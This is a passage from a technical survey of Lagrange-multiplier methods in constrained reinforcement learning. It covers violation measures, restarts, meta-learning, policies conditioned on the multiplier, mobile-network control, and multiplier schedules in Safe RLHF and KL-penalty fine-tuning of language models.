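Ding and Lavaei measure the net violation over all episodes and replace a negative total with zero. Suppose a robot with a limit of 25 switches task every eight episodes, and its cost follows the same pattern after each switch:

| Episode after the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 55 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
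| Cost minus limit | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −10 | −15 | −20 |

The excess and the slack each add up to 50 per switch. After 100 switches, the long-run violation is therefore zero, although the robot has exceeded its limit 300 times and the positive violation is 5,000.

Ding and Lavaei defend the measure with the examples of supply chains and energy systems, where a surplus at one time can make up for a shortage at another. They also point out that an agent can't be expected to satisfy a constraint in every episode when it doesn't know how the constraint will change. That makes some violations unavoidable, but it doesn't justify subtracting slack from them.

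Wei and colleagues' guarantee of "zero constraint violation" uses the same kind of sum. Their algorithm aims for a slightly stricter limit than the real one, and the resulting slack offsets the bursts of violation. The guarantee holds only in very long runs. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, it requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes. In a small simulated grid world, their algorithm satisfied the constraint while two others failed, so it can work in much shorter runs than the theory requires.

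*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi et al., 2024) instead bounds the positive violation, so slack in some episodes can't offset violations in others. Over T episodes, this violation grows at most like √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how much the environment changes, so every change loosens the bound. The bound still covers only the total, so it allows one large burst as readily as many small ones.

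### Restarting by the clock or on an alarm

Scheduled restarts usually don't coincide with task switches. If a switch occurs at a random point in an epoch, the agent uses an outdated policy for half an epoch on average, and most restarts happen when no switch has occurred. A change detector could restart the agent only when needed. Ding and Lavaei left this to future work and suggested adapting the general-purpose method MASTER.

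MASTER turned out to be a poor candidate. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved that its detector can't raise an alarm in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, so in those runs MASTER effectively restarts at random. In tests on simple choice problems without states, restarts based on standard change-detection statistics consistently outperformed MASTER. The same researchers later found an error in MASTER's proof that they believe can't be repaired.

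*DARLING* (2026) presents a change detector for problems without constraints. At regular intervals, the agent takes entirely random actions for an episode, which the algorithm uses only to test whether the average rewards or the transition probabilities have changed. When the test signals a change, the algorithm resets the learner and clears the detector's data. The method needs no variation budget. In small problems, its loss provably grows with the square root of the number of episodes, more slowly than with scheduled restarts.

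Random probing is hard to accept under a safety constraint, because it would regularly cause collisions. A detector could use the ordinary cost measurements instead, but it would then respond late to a change of reward, as dual ascent does.

Any detector has to trade delay against false alarms. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) formalise this trade-off in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* as minimising a bound on the delay that holds with high probability, while keeping the probability of a false alarm low. For a multiplier, the right balance also depends on what the alarm triggers.

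Suppose the delivery robot adapts instantly, switches from A to B with λ carried over, and gets an alarm after three iterations, when it has accumulated a violation of 8.1. Resetting λ to zero brings the total to 48, compared with 30 if nobody had intervened, so the reset does harm even when the alarm is correct. A warm start at λ = 3.5 brings the total to 13. A false alarm during task B would add 40 to the violation with the reset and 5 with the warm start.

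A correct alarm with the warm start therefore saves 17, enough to offset about three false alarms. If the robot spends 1,000 iterations in B between switches, the probability of a false alarm must stay below about 0.34% per iteration for the detector to be a net benefit. A detector that uses noisy costs from a dozen episodes at a time may need a high threshold to achieve this, which would lengthen the detection delay.

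*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a method that tries to act before the environment changes. LILAC+ forecasts features of the environment, such as traffic density, and divides the predicted speed of change by the fastest change from which the agent has recently recovered safely. When this ratio exceeds 1, it tightens the constraints. In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or none. But its detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment didn't test whether LILAC+ could detect an unknown change.

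### Learning a starting policy

Restarting from a uniform policy discards what the agent learned from similar tasks. Meta-learning instead uses earlier tasks to find a starting point from which the agent can learn a new task quickly. Khattar, Ding and colleagues learn both a starting policy and a step size this way in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Within each task they use CRPO, an algorithm without a multiplier. At each update, CRPO compares the estimated cost with the limit. If the cost is within the limit, it takes a step that increases reward. If not, it ignores reward and takes a step that reduces cost. After M updates with step size α, both the lost reward and the violation of the policy it returns are at most:

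2D/(αM) + kα

Here k is a constant that depends on the problem, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy to the best one, a measure of how different they are. If the best policy always takes the same one of four actions, starting from a uniform policy gives D = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Starting from a policy that already takes that action 80% of the time gives D ≈ 0.22, which makes the first term about six times smaller.

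After each task, the meta-learner moves the starting policy towards that task's final policy and adjusts the step size. It keeps a minimum probability for every action, because D would be infinite if the starting policy ruled out an action that the new task requires. Learning a starting policy helps less when the best policies for different tasks have little in common, since no single starting policy is close to all of them.

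CRPO has no dual lag because it stores no penalty that could shrink to nothing during an easy task or grow under an impossible constraint. Once it measures a violation, it devotes the whole next update to reducing cost. As with CPO, an unsuitable starting policy or outdated cost estimates can still cause violations. CRPO also reacts only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

Alternating between reward and cost steps also causes violations. Suppose the delivery robot uses CRPO with plain gradient steps of size 0.1. When it is at task B's speed limit of 1, a reward step raises its speed to 1.4, four cost steps bring it back to 1, and the cycle repeats. The excess never goes above 0.4, whereas it peaked at 1.64 under dual ascent with a policy that adapts at the same rate (and η = 0.1). But the excess under CRPO averages 0.2 per iteration for as long as the task lasts, so after about 180 iterations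 its total exceeds the 35.8 that dual ascent accumulated. A smaller step reduces the excess in each cycle but slows learning, and the two terms of the bound describe the same trade-off.

Khattar and colleagues' guarantees apply to the policy that CRPO returns at the end of a task, so they don't cover these transients. They also concern the violation averaged over tasks, so slack in one task can cancel a violation in another.

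The same approach could supply a starting multiplier for dual ascent. If the meta-learner averaged the final multipliers of tasks A and B, λ would start at 2.5, and the total violation in B would be 15, compared with 30 under carry-over. If the agent can recognise the task, saving a multiplier for each one would work better than averaging.

### Staying within the limit while adapting

*Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) presents a method that provably keeps the policy safe at every stage of adaptation. The method first trains a starting policy that meets the limit in every task of a given family. It then adapts that policy by repeatedly solving a small constrained problem that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. As in CPO, each solution includes freshly computed multipliers, so there is no dual lag.

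The agent gives up some reward for this safety. The strict guarantee compares the result only with the best policy that stays a certain distance below the limit. For a result close to the true optimum, the proof allows violations up to a bound that grows with the differences between tasks. The guarantee in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) also assumes that the agent knows which task it faces.

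Ni and Kamgarpour drop that assumption. In a simulator, where violations do no harm, their method learns one policy that is safe in all tasks and several better policies for particular tasks. In the real task, the agent starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the most promising task-specific one. If the measured rewards or costs differ too much from those predicted for that policy, the algorithm discards it and starts again with the next.

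The safe policy's margin determines how quickly the mixture can shift toward the candidate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 2 and negligible estimation errors, the first mixture gives the candidate a weight of 1/11. The weight approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that with high probability every mixture meets the limit, and that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

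The conditions are demanding because, for the same discount factor and margin, the simulator has to contain a task that differs from the real one by no more than about 0.0013 in any reward, cost or transition probability. The guarantee also covers only expected cost. The agent carries out a mixture by drawing one of the two policies at the start of each episode, so in one episode out of eleven it runs an untested candidate from beginning to end. That episode can far exceed the limit while the average stays within it. The experiments used a seven-by-seven grid world, where such violations matter less than on a robot.

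Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object to expected-cost limits for this reason and instead require the agent to avoid all unsafe states with high probability. They judge safety from the agent's physical state and its belief about which task it is in. Suppose a robot is driving fast towards an obstacle and can stop in time only if the floor is dry. If it is 95% sure that the floor is dry, its probability of staying safe is 0.95. If a small slip lowers that belief to 40%, the probability falls to 0.4 at the same position and speed.

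Li and colleagues train a network to estimate this probability and use it to block risky actions. In a new task the agent updates its belief at each step without retraining, so it doesn't have to wait for a multiplier to adjust. The theory assumes that the task comes from a known distribution and stays fixed throughout an episode. If the floor became wet halfway through, the robot could still be confident that it was dry and brake too late.

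## Policies that take the multiplier as an input

In Li and colleagues' method, the agent's networks stay fixed in a new task and only its belief about the task changes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give λ a similar role. They train one policy that receives λ as an input alongside the usual state, and during operation they update λ but not the network. The method is called state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning because λ becomes part of the state. (In ALaM's multiplier network, by contrast, λ is the output.)

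Training draws many values of λ at random. For each value, a standard algorithm trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost, without any dual update. If training succeeds, the network acts like the best policy for whatever λ it receives. Operation then repeats two steps:

1. Run the policy for an epoch of T₀ time steps with the current λ.
2. Apply dual ascent to λ, using the average cost over those steps.

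### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues designed the method for problems in which no fixed penalty weight produces the required behaviour. Their example is an agent that patrols two regions, R1 and R2, from a base, R0. From the base it must go to R1 or R2, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing at random between its two permitted moves at every step, since it then spends a third of its time in each place.

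These requirements are minimums, so each region has a multiplier that rises while the agent spends too little time there. The weighted reward per step is 1 at the base, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2.

| Multipliers | Best behaviour for the weighted reward |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base every second step |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 forever |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 forever |
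| Both exactly 1 | Anything, since every place pays the same |

If a policy spends half its time at the base, at least one region gets no more than a quarter of its time, and a policy that stays in one region neglects the other. The right behaviour is permitted only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but those values also permit every other behaviour. This is an extreme case of the ties mentioned in the first section.

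A changing λ solves the problem. The next table shows the update calculated by hand with η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, the values used in the original experiment. The calculation assumes that the agent prefers the base in a tie and ignores the occasional step needed to change regions.

| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 | Stay in R1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.08 | Stay in R2 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 | Alternate between base and R1 |
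| 4 | 0.83 | 0.92 | Alternate between base and R2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Alternate between base and R1 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 1.00 | Alternate between base and R2 |

After the sixth epoch, the multipliers return to 1.08 and 0.92 and the cycle repeats. No single epoch meets both requirements, but over each cycle the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place. λ tracks how much more time the agent needs to spend in each region.

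### What the theorem guarantees

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem from the first section, for an agent that always acts on a best policy for the current λ, is the general version of this result. It has three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every requirement with a margin.
- At every step, the measured quantity differs from its required level by at most a constant B.
- The average over each epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

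The agent then meets its long-run requirements with probability one, and its expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum. A larger step size η makes λ change faster but weakens the reward guarantee.

The third assumption is doubtful when epochs are short, because the agent starts each epoch wherever the last one ended. A second version of the theorem allows for this if T₀ is long enough, but longer epochs also delay λ's response. A trained network only approximates the best policies, which adds further error.

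Fixed weights can also fail in less artificial problems. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) simulated buildings that had to keep their combined use of grid electricity below 27% of peak demand without postponing their own needs forever. Of 414 policies trained with different pairs of fixed weights, only seven met both requirements. Policies that took the multipliers as inputs also met both, but only if neighbouring buildings averaged their copies of λ. Without averaging, each building compared its use with an equal share of the limit, and the multipliers of the two buildings with double demand rose to the cap of 15, which looks like the windup that an impossible constraint produces.

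### A task switch without retraining

When λ changes in ordinary training, the policy has to learn the behaviour that suits the new value. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method on the monitoring problem, λ₁ rose above 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy did not switch to staying in R1 until about epoch 390,000. Meanwhile, λ₁ kept rising and the agent fell further behind its requirement. The state-augmented policy switched in the same epoch that λ₁ passed 1.

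A policy with λ as an input therefore behaves like the delivery robot that adapts at once, and the remaining lag comes mainly from λ. The policy also needs no critics during operation, so it avoids the errors that outdated critics could cause in CPO after a switch.

Giving the policy λ as an input helps most when the cost limit changes, because the best policy for a given λ doesn't depend on the limit. Suppose the delivery robot is in task A, with λ = 1, when the limit drops from 1 to 0.5. λ must now rise to 1.5, so at η = 0.1 the total violation is 5, but the policy doesn't need retraining.

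After the dynamics change, adjusting λ can only switch the policy among behaviours that the network learned under the old dynamics. For example, it can make a robot with a worn wheel slow down, but it can't make the robot steer in a way the network hasn't learned.

A change of reward doesn't affect a fixed network. A delivery robot trained only on task A would keep driving at speed 1 when task B began. That happens to be the right speed in both tasks, but in general the agent would keep pursuing the old reward. To respond to the new task, the network would need the robot's urgency as a second input. The robot would then speed up as soon as task B began and cause the same violations as in the worked example.

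### Starting from zero

The published algorithm starts λ at zero. In the monitoring problem, with the step size above, it takes 23 epochs for either multiplier to exceed 1. By then the agent is roughly 20 time steps short of the required time in each region.

In *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025), Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues started the multipliers at predicted values instead of zero. Their policy sets the power of 100 transmitters, each paired with a receiver that needs a minimum average data rate and has its own multiplier. After training the policy, they ran it on many network layouts, recorded the average multipliers, and trained a second neural network to predict these averages for a new layout. Its inputs are the data rates that the receivers get when every transmitter uses full power.

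On 64 test layouts, starting from the predicted multipliers roughly halved the time the worst-served receivers took to come within 5% to 10% of the required rate. However, Uslu and colleagues compared this only with starting from zero, not with starting from a nonzero constant such as the average multiplier over all training layouts.

Even when λ starts at a good value, it has to keep changing. Neighbouring transmitters interfere with each other, so they take turns transmitting, much as the patrolling agent alternates between regions. The policy did worse when Uslu and colleagues held λ fixed at its average or its best value.

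Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use λ to adjust the network's action probabilities rather than giving it to the network as an input. Their method, A-Lag, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost. A-Lag starts λ at zero in every new task and updates it after each episode, so the first episode has no added penalty. In all five test environments, violations became less frequent after that episode, partly because the network itself also adapts to the history of the task. Compared with the same network at λ = 0, the multiplier lowered the violation rate in all five, though only slightly in one.

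### Giving the policy the limit itself

A policy can also take the cost limit as its input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains such a policy on a selection of limits, together with value estimates that extend to limits not used in training. When the designer changes the limit, the policy responds immediately, with no dual lag, because it doesn't have to wait for λ to adjust.

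The drawback is that nothing corrects the policy if it exceeds the cost limit. After a change in dynamics, the same input may lead to a much higher cost, and the agent will continue as before, whereas a multiplier updated from measured costs would rise.

### ATTUNE and its table of multipliers

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) compares both kinds of input in a simulated mobile network. One program saves energy by switching cells off. A second program, possibly from another company, moves users between the remaining cells to balance the load. The constraint is on the share of users who have no coverage or receive less than 80% of the data rate they need. The network operator sets a target for this share, such as 5%. In the paper's method, ATTUNE, only the energy-saving program receives λ.

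The first difficulty is choosing which multipliers to train on. With values between 0.4 and 15, only one of five trained policies could reach the loosest of three service levels. A wider range of 0.1 to 50 improved coverage, but about half of the training samples then produced worse service than anyone would want. The resulting policies saved 7 to 9 percentage points less energy than policies trained for a single target.

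ATTUNE draws service targets instead of multipliers. It keeps a table that lists a multiplier for each of six targets between 2.5% and 13%, and each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw a target at random and read off its multiplier, interpolating between entries.
2. Multiply this value by a random factor, so that the policy also learns about nearby multipliers.
3. Run a full episode with λ fixed and train both programs.
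4. If the measured cost near a target was too high, raise that target's multiplier by a few per cent. If it was too low, reduce it.

The table therefore tracks changes in the policy's response to λ. At all three service levels, the finished policies' energy savings were within about a third of a percentage point of those of specially trained policies.

### A multiplicative update

During operation, both networks stay fixed and only λ changes. With the target as d, the update is:

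λ ← λ × exp(η(J_C − d)/d)

ATTUNE then clips λ to a range slightly wider than the table's. The update is dual ascent on the logarithm of λ, which suits multipliers that differ by more than a factor of ten between targets. With η = 0.5, a cost of twice the target multiplies λ by 1.65, and a cost of zero multiplies it by 0.61. λ can't start at zero, because the update would keep it there, so it starts at 1 by default.

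For small deviations, Ko and colleagues derive how quickly λ settles. Let e be the distance of log λ from its correct value, and let a measure how strongly the cost responds to log λ, as a fraction of the target. Then:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)eₙ + (η/d) × noise

The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηa per update, so the response time is about 1/(ηa) updates. If the noise has variance ω², the variance of log λ settles at:

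ηω² / (d²(2a − ηa²))

For small steps, doubling η halves the response time and makes the fluctuations about 1.4 times as large. At a target of 5%, a was about 0.33. With η = 0.5 and one update per simulated day, this gives a response time of about six days and a standard deviation of 0.52 in log λ. Even after settling, λ is therefore often too high or too low by a factor of 1.7. In an experiment with a related policy, increasing η eightfold made the fluctuations 3.5 times as large, close to the predicted 3.2.

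ATTUNE also has a summation identity like the one for training in the worked example. Over any N updates in which λ doesn't reach the edge of its range:

average cost − d = (d/(ηN)) × (final log λ − initial log λ)

This holds exactly for the measured costs, regardless of the noise or how the policy responds. Each time clipping takes effect, it adds a correction. When clipping keeps λ at its maximum, the average cost can stay above the target indefinitely.

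### Changing the target, load and partner

Ko and colleagues tested five trained policies in runs of 240 simulated days, with a change every 40 days. They tightened the target from 5% to 3%, then restored it, reduced the number of users from 100 to 75, then restored it, and finally replaced the load-balancing program with one from a different training run. In the last ten days of every 40-day period, at least four of the five policies had an average cost within half a percentage point of the target.

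Policies took a median of 18 to 19 days to settle after each load change and after the target returned to 5%, and 11 days after the change of partner. These times include a ten-day averaging window, so none could be shorter than ten days. When Ko and colleagues made changes every 20 days instead, only two of five policies settled in time after the target returned to 5%, and only two did after the load was reduced.

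The local formula accounts for most of the delay. The slower changes required log λ to move by about 2. With a = 0.33, the ten-day average should come within tolerance after about 17 days, close to the measured time.

The identity gives the size of the violations. Tightening the target from 5% to 3% should require log λ to rise by about 2, since the reverse change required a similar fall. At η = 0.5, the net excess is then the same as from four days at twice the new target. The same calculation applies when the number of users returns to 100, with 5% as the target. Relaxing the target or reducing the load wastes energy but causes no violation at first.

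ATTUNE carried λ over after every change of target, while the comparison policy without feedback switched to the table's value for the new target. The operator could easily combine the two by multiplying λ, when the target changes, by the ratio of the table's entry for the new target to its entry for the old one. This would remove most of the lag while keeping any correction that λ had already made for the current load and partner. It would not help when the load or partner changes, because the table has no entries for them.

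Further tests compared feedback with fixed inputs. The table below shows how many cases ended with an average cost within 0.005 (half a percentage point) of the target.

| Test | Fixed λ from the table | ATTUNE | Fixed target as input | Target as input, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original partner, three targets | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 50, 75 or 100 users | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
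| Partner from another training run | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Feedback mattered far more than the choice of input. Once measured costs were used to correct its input, a policy in the style of Yao and colleagues did almost as well as ATTUNE, saving about half a percentage point less energy at the same cost.

The result for the 20 new pairs covers only the second half of each 30-day run, so it excludes the initial transient. Three pairs were above 5%, by at most 0.07 percentage points, and lowering the target to 4.8% brought all 20 below 5%. Recalibrating an older method for each partner saved slightly more energy (26.0% vs. 25.2%) and kept the cost lower, but required a separate round of tests for every new partner.

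### Where adjusting λ stops helping

λ can only select behaviours that the policy has learned. With 125 and 150 users, the cost under ATTUNE was 10.7% and 27.6%, with λ at its maximum. No setting could have met the 5% target, since even switching on every cell exceeded it. A simple rule that stopped cells from switching off in heavy traffic did better, at 9.2% and 24.3%. The cap on λ does at least limit windup during such an overload.

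A gap in training can have the same effect when the target is achievable. Ko and colleagues trained energy-saving programs with 75 users and ran them with 100, alongside partners trained with 100. Only 12 of 20 pairs reached the target. For two of the five energy-saving programs, the required λ was above the permitted range. Widening the range might not have helped, because nobody had tested how the policy behaves outside it.

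The method also relies on cost falling as λ rises. If raising λ increased the cost over some range, the update would raise λ again. ATTUNE forces its table to be monotone, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy's behaviour is monotone. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, the predicted cost of the next action never rises with λ. The actual cost of an episode can still rise, because different actions lead to different situations. On a simulated four-legged robot, their multiplier reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

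Both the theorem and the identity concern averages, which can hide bursts of violations. The patrolling agent meets its requirements by neglecting each region in turn, and a robot that met a collision limit this way would alternate between reckless and overcautious driving.

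## Multipliers in the safety training of language models

Developers also use multipliers to train large language models. The policy is the probability that the model assigns to each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a learned cost for harmful content and a multiplier to weigh it against helpfulness. They trained one model in three rounds, changing the prompts, the reward and the cost each round.

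### A limit on a learned harm score

Write x for a prompt and y for the model's response. The training problem is:

maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ d

R measures helpfulness and C measures harm. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses separately on the two qualities and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The cost model learned to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero. A very harmless response can therefore offset a harmful one, which can't happen with a count of collisions. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score zero or less, but settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition.

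The policy update uses PPO and divides the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did. The multiplier follows its own rule:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

Here α is the step size and J_C is a moving average of the cost scores. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the speed of λ depend on its size. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²(J_C − d), so at λ = 0.1 it moves a hundred times more slowly than at λ = 1. The rule amounts to subtracting α(J_C − d) from 1/λ, which gives a new version of the summation identity:

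net violation ≈ (1/starting λ − 1/final λ)/α

With α = 0.01, λ rises from 1 to 5 after a net violation of 80. For λ to rise from 0.1 to 1, the net violation must reach 900, compared with 90 under plain dual ascent with the same step size. Dai and colleagues expect the multiplier to reflect any change in harm rapidly, but by this calculation it does so only when λ is already fairly large.

The rule also allows downward windup, because λ never reaches zero and slack keeps accumulating in 1/λ. Suppose λ starts at 1 with α = 0.04, and the cost stays 3 below the limit for 100 steps. λ falls to about 0.08, and returning to 1 takes a net violation of 300. Under plain dual ascent, λ would have stopped at zero and needed a net violation of only 25 to return to 1. When violations accumulate instead, λ grows explosively as the net violation approaches 1/(αλ₀), where λ₀ is the starting value, so λ needs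 a cap if the model can't meet its limit.

### Three rounds with three starting points

The appendix lists the multiplier's settings for each round.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost limit d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each round therefore started from a chosen value of λ rather than the one the previous round had reached. This was probably wise given the windup just described, because if a model had stayed below its limit for much of a round, the next round would have started with a tiny multiplier.

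The start of a round resembles a task switch in several ways. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. They also trained new reward and cost models and used the latest version of the language model as the new reference.

A change in the prompt mix alone can change the average cost. Suppose the model's cost averages −6 on easy prompts and +4 on adversarial ones. If 30% of prompts are adversarial, the overall average is −3, which is the limit. If 40% are, the average rises to −2, above the limit, even though the model answers each prompt as before. With the settings of round 2, λ would then take about 25 steps to rise from 0.5 to 1.

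It is unclear whether anything like this happened, because the paper plots λ and cost only for the first round. The plot covers about 300 steps, and its axes reach 6 for λ and run from 2 down to −6 for cost. λ therefore probably rose to several times its starting value, and it was smaller once the model met the limit. Even with full records, the rounds would be hard to compare, because from round 2 training also pulled the cost model's scores towards zero. A score of −3 therefore might not mean the same level of harm in different rounds.

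On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after round 3. A separate experiment compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the learned multiplier. Both results come from finished models, so they would not show a burst of harmful responses early in a round.

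### A penalty that aims for a target

Language-model training had used an adjustable penalty before this, for a different purpose. A model that only maximises a learned reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original one. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β to reach a chosen target:

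e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

They call this a "log-space proportional controller" because the change in log β is proportional to the error. In PID terms, though, it is an integral controller on log β, because β keeps its accumulated value when the error returns to zero. The update is nearly the same as the one Ko and colleagues later used for mobile networks, with clipping added. The controller aims for a target rather than enforcing a limit, so it lowers β whenever the model is closer to the original than intended.

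Clipping limits the controller to changing β by at most 2% per update, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 updates. In the style experiments, where each batch had 1,024 episodes, that is about 6% of the run. A divergence of ten times the target raises β no faster than one of 1.2 times the target, so the total excess during the delay has no fixed bound.

The start of training is a particular problem because the model is identical to its reference, so the error is at its lower bound and β falls. If the divergence takes 100 updates to approach the target, β will have dropped to about 13% of its initial value. The same thing would happen each time the designer replaces the reference model.

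*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an experiment that may show the consequences. With this kind of controller and an initial coefficient of 0.05, PPO's reward began to fall midway through training. The model had moved far from the original, and the divergence penalty had grown until it dominated the reward. This is consistent with the coefficient responding too late, although the penalty would have grown with the divergence even at a constant β.

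Ziegler and colleagues removed one cause of sudden changes in the right β, shifts in the scale of the reward. When they collected human judgements throughout training, they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and normalised its scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's text. Retraining could therefore change which responses scored well but not the overall scale of the scores.

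### Multipliers for agents with budgets

Recent systems apply multipliers to agents that use tools, hold long conversations or make decisions that cost money. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained a customer-service agent for food delivery that may offer compensation. The reward combines the simulated customer's satisfaction with a score for the quality of each turn, and λ is the penalty for a costly action. They describe the controller as PID, with e for the excess over the budget:

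λ ← λ + K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe

The result is clipped between zero and a maximum. Like the 2024 formula of Chen and colleagues, this update adds the whole PID output to the previous λ, so each term does not play the role its name suggests. The K_P term accumulates the violations, as dual ascent does, the K_D term adds up to proportional control, and the K_I term accumulates the violations twice.

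Because of the double accumulation, λ can settle away from the bounds only when both e and Σe are zero, so the agent has to fall below its limit by as much in total as it has exceeded it. Suppose the delivery robot switches from task A to task B with a policy that adapts at once, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.0025 and no derivative term. In small steps, it exceeds its limit by a total of 22 and then stays below it by a total of 22. Dual ascent with η = 0.1 would exceed the limit by a total of 30 and would not go below it afterwards. Exceeding the limit and making up for it later may be acceptable for compensation payments, where later savings offset earlier spending, but it is not acceptable for harmful actions.

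Other systems give each constraint its own multiplier:

- *CLAUSE* has separate prices for the size of the graph it searches, the number of interaction steps and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it uses.
- *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trains clinical agents with one multiplier for safety and another for the cost of diagnostic tests. It caps the safety multiplier at 6, because missing a serious case is so costly that λ would otherwise grow large and destabilise training. With the cap, the agent may keep exceeding its safety limit, so the benchmark reports the safety levels directly.
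- *CAPO* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and searches for better system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent receives. It keeps a pool of prompts and ranks them by performance minus the weighted violations. When a multiplier changes, a different prompt can move to the top without any retraining, much as a policy that reads λ can change its behaviour at once.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes using one multiplier per constraint as the standard approach in constrained RLHF. But several multipliers are harder to tune than one because they all act on the same policy. In tests outside language models, *LOCU* (2026) found that PID multipliers kept several costs near their limits only within a narrow range of gains, which included K_I = 10⁻³. Stooke and colleagues found that a much wider range of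 gains worked with a single constraint.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of learned and fixed penalties for tool-using agents. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete requests by writing code over many turns. Each episode had a budget drawn at random from a fixed set, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. They trained separate policies for budgets on tokens, tool calls and steps.

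Two of the eleven training objectives learn a separate penalty for each budget value. Rate penalizes exceeding a budget more heavily the more often the agent exceeds it. It caps the penalty at 1, the full reward for success, so that a successful attempt that exceeds the budget never scores below a failed attempt within it. Dual combines a learned penalty of at most 0.5 for exceeding the budget with a penalty of at most 0.5 that grows with the size of the excess.

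Averaged over budgets, Dual came closest to the best method's rate of success within budget. A fixed return of −1 for exceeding the budget generally kept agents within it most reliably, while a smooth fixed penalty had the highest success rate at more individual budgets than any other method. Learning the multiplier was therefore useful but not clearly necessary. Each method used one random seed per setting, so small differences between methods mean little.

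No public study appears to have recorded λ while a language-model agent moved from one task to another. The closest record is in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), where a model trained with λ fixed at 2 continued training on the same task with an adjustable λ. λ rose while the cost was above the limit and then fell, and the run needed only 20 steps.

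### Solving for the multiplier

For language models, a designer can sometimes calculate λ instead of waiting for it to adjust. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same helpfulness and harm scores. For a fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability of each response by exp((R − λC)/β) and rescales the results. Finding λ is then a one-dimensional convex problem.

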